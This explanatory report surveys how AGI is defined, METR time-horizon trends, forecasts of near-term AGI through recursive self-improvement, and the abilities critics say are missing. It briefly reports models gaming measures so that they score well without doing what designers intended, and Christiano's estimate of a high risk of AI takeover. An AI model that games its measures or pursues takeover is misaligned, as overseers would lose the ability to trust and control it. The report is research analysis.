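# How far off human-level general AI is, and whether the difficulty is technical or social

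## What human-level AI means, and the ways it could be hard to reach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. The term goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to a short note on definitions by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was also taken up by a few researchers who kept pursuing thinking machines when the idea was out of fashion. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal.

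In arguments about how far off AGI is, people often disagree about both what current machines can do and what a machine would have to do to count as AGI.

### How developers build current systems

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they have the network predict each next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next words more probable. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks next-word prediction is an unusual task because a network has to learn a good deal about the world, as well as grammar, to do it well. Hastings-Woodhouse's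 *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* lists the inputs as data, algorithms and compute (the chips and the time they run), and notes that models have generally become more capable as developers spent more compute on them.

After pre-training, a network only continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason through problems before answering. For reasoning, they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, such as formal proofs or code that comes with tests. Hastings-Woodhouse gives this as one explanation for the steep gains in mathematics and coding. The training signal from an ordinary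 job is much less clear, because colleagues may give conflicting feedback and several outputs may be acceptable.

Developers then turn models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a search engine, a file system or a program that runs code. The model writes a command, other software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The weights usually do not change during this process. Any information the agent gains during a job is held in its context window, which is the text it can process at once, or in notes it saves to a file. This differs from continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skills from experience after training has ended, and which several definitions of AGI depend on.

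Researchers often express how much such an agent can do alone as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR collects tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, runs the model on them and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires more reliability. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. The model may need far less time than a person to do the same task. The tasks come from software work, and it is unclear how well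 the trend in time horizons carries over to other kinds of labour.

### Four ways to define the goal

One approach defines AGI by its range of abilities. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems on performance and generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels as 0 (no AI), "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the chatbots of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI under this scheme, and proposes several grades of generality instead of two.

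Morris and colleagues also decided that a system need not be conscious, work the way a brain does, or be in use to count as AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they left out deployment because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. That choice affects whether social obstacles can delay AGI at all.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the range of abilities into a score. They count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. They gave each ability ten points and divided those points among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for linking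 pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. One sample task is to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
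| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These are still the only published scores; in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no later model. The 57% total does not mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to human-level AI, because it is a plain sum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a sum lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called general. Hendrycks and colleagues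 largely concede this. They say that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also warn against mistaking workarounds for abilities, such as using a huge context window in place of memory. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

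Another approach defines human-level AI by the economic work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This comes closer to what investors and workers care about, but it is hard to apply. The charter does not list the work, set a threshold beyond "most", or specify whether physical labour counts. OpenAI has also used looser wording. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers only to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their own definition because, they argue, a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They also say that their score does not predict automation.

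The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more precise definition, which compares the machine with professionals. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre schoolteacher would not meet it, provided teaching counts as primarily non-physical.

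Finally, one can write a list of tests. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks when someone will devise, test and announce the first "general AI system". Its criteria, in the copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves, call for a single unified system that can

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask the machine exchange text, images and audio with it;
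- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields.

The copy of the question at Mantic also requires a score of 90% on a set of programming problems. Metaculus runs a parallel question on "weakly general" AI with an easier list, which includes mathematics from a US college entrance exam and, according to The Decoder, exploring all the rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Lists like these are easy to check, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the main one both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight. A system could meet every criterion and still be unable to do most jobs that people do from a laptop.

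### One model, different verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Its weaker predecessors already counted as Emerging AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, so Astra reaches at least that level. Agüera y Arcas would also count it as AGI. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's LLMs were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

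Astra has not passed the Metaculus list. About seven weeks after its release, the Metaculus question was still open, with a median forecast of November 2030. Excelling at text and code does not show that a model can assemble a model car, as the list requires. Nobody has published a score for Astra on the well-educated-adult standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2025 fail that standard because it requires parity across the full profile of abilities, and theirs has gaps. Astra's result would depend heavily on memory storage. Two people can therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Some, but not all, of the public dispute over whether AGI has arrived is of this kind.

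### How to read a forecast

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The other 50% covers later dates and the chance that it never happens, so the spread matters as much as the median. In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system had a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Summarizing this as "forecasters expect AGI in 2030" omits the quarter of the probability that falls after October 2036.

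Some dates are conditional as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then asked for the year on the assumption that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the one question and 2050 to the other, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the plain probability of AGI by 2050, one multiplies:

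0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The unconditional probability by 2050 is 40%. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80), which is between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the two medians may not come from the same people, but it shows that "experts say 2050" overstates what the panel said.

The two groups answered different questions about different events, so the twenty-year gap between their medians doesn't measure how far they disagree about machines. Small changes of wording can matter even within one group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours reviews, the median date for machines that do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047, but the same researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2079.

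### One technical claim and three social ones

The technical claim is that nobody yet knows how to build AGI. It has a milder and a stronger form, and a system that could do the work would refute both. The milder form is that a few components are missing. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues listed continual learning, hallucination (confidently making up facts) and intuitive physics among the remaining barriers. The stronger form is that training ever larger networks on text and verifiable tasks will never lead to AGI, however much compute is used.

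Other people say that the difficulty is social, and they mean quite different things by it.

Some people who call the difficulty social mean that intelligence depends on belonging to a society. People become competent by growing up among others who correct them, hold them to account and pass on tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully put into words. On this view, a machine outside that life lacks something that no amount of text can replace. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes among its definitions one in which communities collectively construct and measure intelligent performance. This view is closer to the technical one than it looks, since engineers could perhaps supply what is missing by giving machines a place in human institutions.

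Others mean that AGI is whatever people agree to call AGI. The definitions above give this some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on a panel's agreement, and Metaculus lets its administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave AGI less prominence in its April 2026 principles than in its 2018 charter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines the assumptions in definitions that start out as neutral yardsticks, including *Levels of AGI*. If the claim is only that people must choose a threshold, it is true and fairly harmless, because the same holds for "adult" or "city". The contentious version is that once people had settled what to call the machine, there would be no fact about its abilities left to find.

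Still others mean that institutions set the pace. Firms have to reorganise before they can use a new technology, regulators and courts have to permit it, and somebody has to build and power the data centres. Whether these delays postpone AGI itself depends on how it is defined. If AGI means a capability, as it does for Morris and colleagues, a slow hospital or a cautious regulator can delay its use but not its existence, unless the delay also restricts the money, chips or electricity available for research. If AGI has to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, a licensing dispute or a power shortage can delay AGI itself. Someone can accept that institutions set the pace but reject the other two social claims, and can even believe that the technical problem is nearly solved.

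## The case that it is only a few years away

People who expect human-level AI within a few years think the technical problem is nearly solved. They reason mostly from trends, in five steps:

1. Measured ability has risen steadily for years.
2. The rise has continued past each wall that critics predicted.
3. Investors and AI companies have already committed the money and computing power to keep going.
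4. AI research is the kind of work that current models do well.
5. AI systems will therefore speed up AI research, and the remaining gaps will close quickly.

If existing trends continued, AGI would arrive gradually. The earliest forecasts depend instead on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. In an interview in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said he expects many of the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated.

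Mathematics is the favourite example of a supposed limit that AI has passed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When models began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 2026, some people responded that perhaps nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that a similar solution had already been published. Then, in the autumn, OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks models now make discoveries in mathematics by connecting ideas from different fields. He had once asked Dario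 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why they never did this despite having absorbed so much knowledge.

This record is strong evidence against the people who predicted the walls, but weaker evidence about the next obstacle. Passing a test can also mean less than it seems to. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had beaten human scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

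In a sign of investors' appetite, Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, accepts that the current pace cannot last indefinitely but sees no evidence that it will slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). However, high spending may not be enough to sustain that pace, because the past trend came with rapidly growing spending. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration.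 If they are right, progress would slow when that growth slowed, even if budgets stayed enormous.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence for a steady rise is METR's series of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, combined three collections of tasks: 66 small steps in software work that take developers 1 to 30 seconds each, longer software tasks (HCAST), and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours (RE-Bench). Difficulty is measured only by how long humans take, so a model that could barely write a paragraph fits on the same scale as one that can write a complex program.

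METR ran each model about eight times on each task. The curve it fitted to the results is logistic, an S-shape that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives a horizon of h / 4^(1/b), so a model whose success falls off slowly has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon.

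In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a new suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the values for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The first four values below come from that revision, and the rest come from METR's later updates.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
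| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but this makes little difference to a trend this steep.

The trend's steepness depends on the starting date. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. In the January revision, METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a doubling time of four to four and a half months. Estimates based only on recent years reflect current methods better, but they rest on fewer models, so a single unusual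 result changes them more. People who think that training models to reason started a lasting change around 2024 will prefer the faster figures, while those who think it gave a one-off boost will expect a return to seven months.

The last value in the table is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. This problem already affected Opus 4.5, whose margin of error extended above 20 hours. METR attributed that upper limit to noise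 from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can still rate the newest models. The research group Epoch AI produces it by combining scores from many benchmarks into one. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of results, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Once models master one benchmark, the index relies on harder ones to measure them.

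Epoch gives GPT-4 about 126 points, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, and puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The points have no natural unit, but Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

That agrees well with the recent METR trend, though the two measures are not independent. The five-point rule comes from METR's results, and both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score. Still, the index makes it less likely that the rise in time horizons is a quirk of one set of tasks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate that the strongest models in late 2026 could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

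### Extending the trend

Suppose that the 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 and log₂(2,000 / 16) = 7.0

| Horizon reached | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | about 14 months: mid-2027 | about 24 months: spring 2028 |
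| One work-year | about 28 months: summer 2028 | about 49 months: spring 2030 |

If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, models would reach a horizon of one work-month in early 2027 and one work-year around the end of 2027. The starting point matters less than the rate. If the true horizon in spring 2026 was 32 hours, each date would come only 89 days earlier.

A model with a one-year horizon would have a 50% chance of finishing a software project that takes a skilled person a year. It would probably be very useful for AI research, but it would meet a definition of AGI only if the same ability extended to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, but used cruder data. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the original study contained little evidence about AGI and,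 if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Time horizons have doubled faster since then, which weakens the argument against those forecasts, but the study still contains little evidence about AGI.

### Reliability, and work that is less tidy

The projected dates are later if models must succeed more than half the time. Under METR's original method, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Mythos Preview had a much longer 80% horizon of just over three hours. Reaching an 80% horizon of a work-month would take 5.8 more doublings, and a work-year 9.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, models would reach a work-month around spring 2028 and a work-year around spring 2029. If it doubles every seven months, those dates move to the second half of 2029 and the second half of 2031.

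For many jobs even 80% is far too low. With the two Mythos Preview values, the formula above gives 99% success for tasks of about four minutes. The far end of a fitted curve is a poor guide, so that number is only an illustration, but it shows how unreliable a model with a long headline horizon can still be. How much this matters depends on how easily errors can be caught. If a program can test the output within seconds, a user can run the model several times and keep the attempt that works. A company is worse off if it discovers in December that its annual accounts have been wrong since March.

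Unlike most work, each of METR's tasks also has a clear goal and a result that a program can score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes models completing very large programming jobs when the result is easy to check, and it treats jobs that need new ideas as a separate category. This is good evidence that models can keep working through long tasks, but it is much less clear whether that ability carries over to work with vague goals.

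Naam compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons he derives from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

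Part of the gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the problem may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four, perhaps because real requests are messier. A constant gap would not weaken the optimists' case much, because exponential growth would soon make up for it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one.

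Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the dates in the table above are wrong for real work, and the error grows every year. But the evidence so far covers a few months at one company. It may also understate progress, because researchers with a better model probably give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. The slow growth is still the strongest evidence against the simple extrapolation, because AI research is the work that the optimists' last two steps depend on.

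### Patel's argument from checkable measures

Mathematics changed quickly partly because anyone can check a proof. Patel argues that AI research will change in the same way. He concedes that models have made much less progress on posing deep questions and founding new fields, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can do either. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

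He adds that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so the invention of group theory matters more to them than the answer to any one puzzle. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a model that is better or cheaper to train. It can find out by experiment, without a theory of why the recipe works. Patiently trying thousands of ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields, would be only moderately interesting in mathematics but extremely valuable in AI.

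His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Several researchers had already identified its main component, a mechanism called attention, as a way to carry information across long texts and to train on many chips in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A system that kept trying combinations might have found the design sooner.

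*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies to a post by Cindy Wu. Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining the measure to be improved. A measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it, and models often find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that resist such gaming, and collecting the data this requires.

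Patel answers that AI research already has good measures. For pre-training, researchers use the loss on held-out text, which is the size of a model's errors when it predicts text that it did not see in training. He also suggests tests that don't depend on any particular way of building AI:

- how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen;
- how quickly a system trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity;
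- how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

He also argues that improvements usually extend beyond the tasks on which researchers first measure them. Google's researchers built the transformer to beat the best results in translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programs, and later found them useful in many other areas. Patel thinks a real advance will show up on many measures at once because intelligence is general.

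On data, he cites a study he funded, in which Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which took no special knowledge of the text's subject. By his account, an AI good at machine learning could do that work too.

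The reply is persuasive about pre-training, where the measure is objective and researchers have improved results on it for years. It is weaker on the abilities that current systems lack, because a low loss on held-out text does not show that a model can run a project for six months or learn a job from experience. The video-game test gets closer, but a developer who trained on thousands of games might produce a system that is good at new games and little else. Patel assumes that intelligence is general enough for improvements in one area to spread to others, which is much of what his critics dispute. The transformer supports his view, but reasoning models support it less because their largest gains have come in mathematics and code.

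Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he expects narrow skill at AI research to produce, within about a year, as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Christiano also expects machine learning to follow mathematics, although he calls it "messier" and more limited by computing power.

### What each forecaster is dating

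The optimists' dates refer to different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, uses two milestones, and only the second clearly resembles AGI. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without any AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

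These predictions and statements are about different kinds of AI. Paul Christiano's forecast, reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is for superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a date in *Automating AI Research* (2026) for a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. OpenAI has a target for an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have spoken of AGI itself.

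| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 chance by November 2027 |
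| Clark | AI able to build its own successor unaided | At least 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI | Within five years, as of April 2025 |

The company heads' predictions are the oldest and vaguest in the table. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI differently, so their leaders may have been predicting different things. A target such as OpenAI's is a plan, with no stated probability of success.

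Lifland et al. and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano also says that numbers of this kind are personal judgements, not the output of a quantitative model. In the same lectures he speaks of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. That is a different forecast, because a takeover requires systems that are capable enough to win and also pursue their own goals.

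Most of these dates are earlier than the time-horizon trend alone would justify because the forecasters expect AI research to accelerate. Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Others interpret the same evidence more cautiously. The blogger Zvi thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives about a 20% chance that an explosive acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether better software can keep producing large gains when computing power and real-world data stay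 roughly fixed.

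## The case that essential abilities are still missing

Many researchers accept that benchmark scores are rising fast but still expect AGI to take much longer. They think AGI is possible but needs abilities that current training does not produce. They expect more computing power to make today's models better at what they already do, but think the missing abilities depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

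Critics most often say that AI still lacks continual learning, sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data), a model of the physical world, reliability on long tasks, and the ability to generalise to unfamiliar problems.

### Continual learning

An agent built on a language model does not get better at a job over months the way a new employee does. It starts its hundredth day with the same weights as its first, plus any notes it has saved. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, gave this as one reason agents could not yet replace an intern, in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

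Karpathy describes what a model picked up in training as a "hazy recollection", whereas the text in its context window is more like working memory. Patel calculated the difference in storage for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. It trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves 0.07 bits of storage in the weights for each token. When the model reads text in its context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not learning, and a lot of training text is repetitive. But they show why a developer can't just enlarge the context window until it holds a record of a whole career, since a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes for a single user, more than twice the size of the model.

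A model could instead keep updating its weights while it works. However, new training tends to damage older skills, networks usually need many examples to learn something, and ordinary work seldom comes with a score to train on. Training a model on its own reflections is also risky. Karpathy attributes this to model collapse, in which a model that learns from its own output loses variety and gets worse.

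So far, developers have mostly relied on longer context windows and saved notes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, doubts that this is enough. He thinks LLMs will need some form of episodic memory, a record of particular events, and probably continuous updates to the model as well (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). He says people are working on both but have some way to go. In 2018 he expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use in 2025, which he now calls too optimistic.

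Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants a more radical change. According to a podcast host cited in Fortune (2025), Sutton called LLMs a "dead end" a few weeks before Karpathy's interview. As Patel explains Sutton's view, animals have to make sense of the world without labels or language, and an AGI should likewise make sense of it from its own experience.

Karpathy would love to see an agent learn from scratch but doubts that it can work. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that was meant to learn to operate web pages with a mouse and keyboard. Because it started with no knowledge, it pressed keys more or less at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Today's computer-using agents are far more competent because developers build them on top of language models. This is a good argument for pre-training on text first, but it doesn't rule out Sutton's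 view that learning should continue afterward.

Optimists can answer that models already learn within the context window. Karpathy recalls a study in which a network saw pairs of numbers that lay on a line and then had to complete a new pair. The researchers found a process inside the network similar to gradient descent, which developers use to adjust weights during training. If learning of this kind is powerful enough, long contexts and good notes might replace much of continual learning. That seems plausible for facts and instructions, such as a client's preference for short emails, but it is much harder for an agent to write down how to judge when that client is about to leave.

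### Sample efficiency

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser interviewed in September 2026, says that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person and to learn and reason better despite having read far less.

The table gives a rough estimate of how far current models are from this, assuming that a token is about three-quarters of a word and that continuous speech runs at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day.

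| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day until age 20 | 220 million |
| Person who hears speech in every waking hour until age 20 | 1 billion |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion |

Llama 3 trained on about 50,000 times as many words as the first person and 10,000 times as many as the second. This is partly because each batch of text changes the weights only slightly, and because next-word prediction rewards a network for learning many facts that no single person needs.

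A common reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. Karpathy's example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes and so must have inherited most of that skill. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network the kind of starting point animals are born with.

Patel objects that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on detailed knowledge the way pre-training does. He puts the genome at three gigabytes, though at two bits for each of its three billion letters it would be only 0.75 gigabytes. The weights of the Llama 3 model take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution seems instead to have found a very good method of learning. Karpathy largely agrees, but adds that pre-training also teaches a network how to learn. If Patel is right, evolution explains why people need so little data, but this doesn't help developers much because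 they don't have a learning method that good.

The senses supply data too. If the eyes send the brain ten million bits a second, twenty years of waking life provide about nine times as much raw data as Llama 3's training text. Much of this is redundant, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. More importantly, people blind from birth learn to talk and reason without visual data. They still have touch and hearing, but their case suggests that the volume of this data does not explain how people learn from so few words.

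Optimists can also reply that inefficiency doesn't matter much, because a developer pays for training once and can then run millions of copies. In the study that Patel funded, better data also explained much of the recent progress in pre-training. This reply is strong where data are plentiful or a program can generate them, but weaker for a rare disease, a company's own procedures or a field only a few months old.

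### A model of the physical world

In this debate, a world model is an internal model a system uses to predict what will happen next, especially as a result of its own actions. The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build them at his company AMI Labs. He considers LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

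LeCun repeated the technical part of this view in Seoul in October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world is not. No robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He thinks LLMs do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable.

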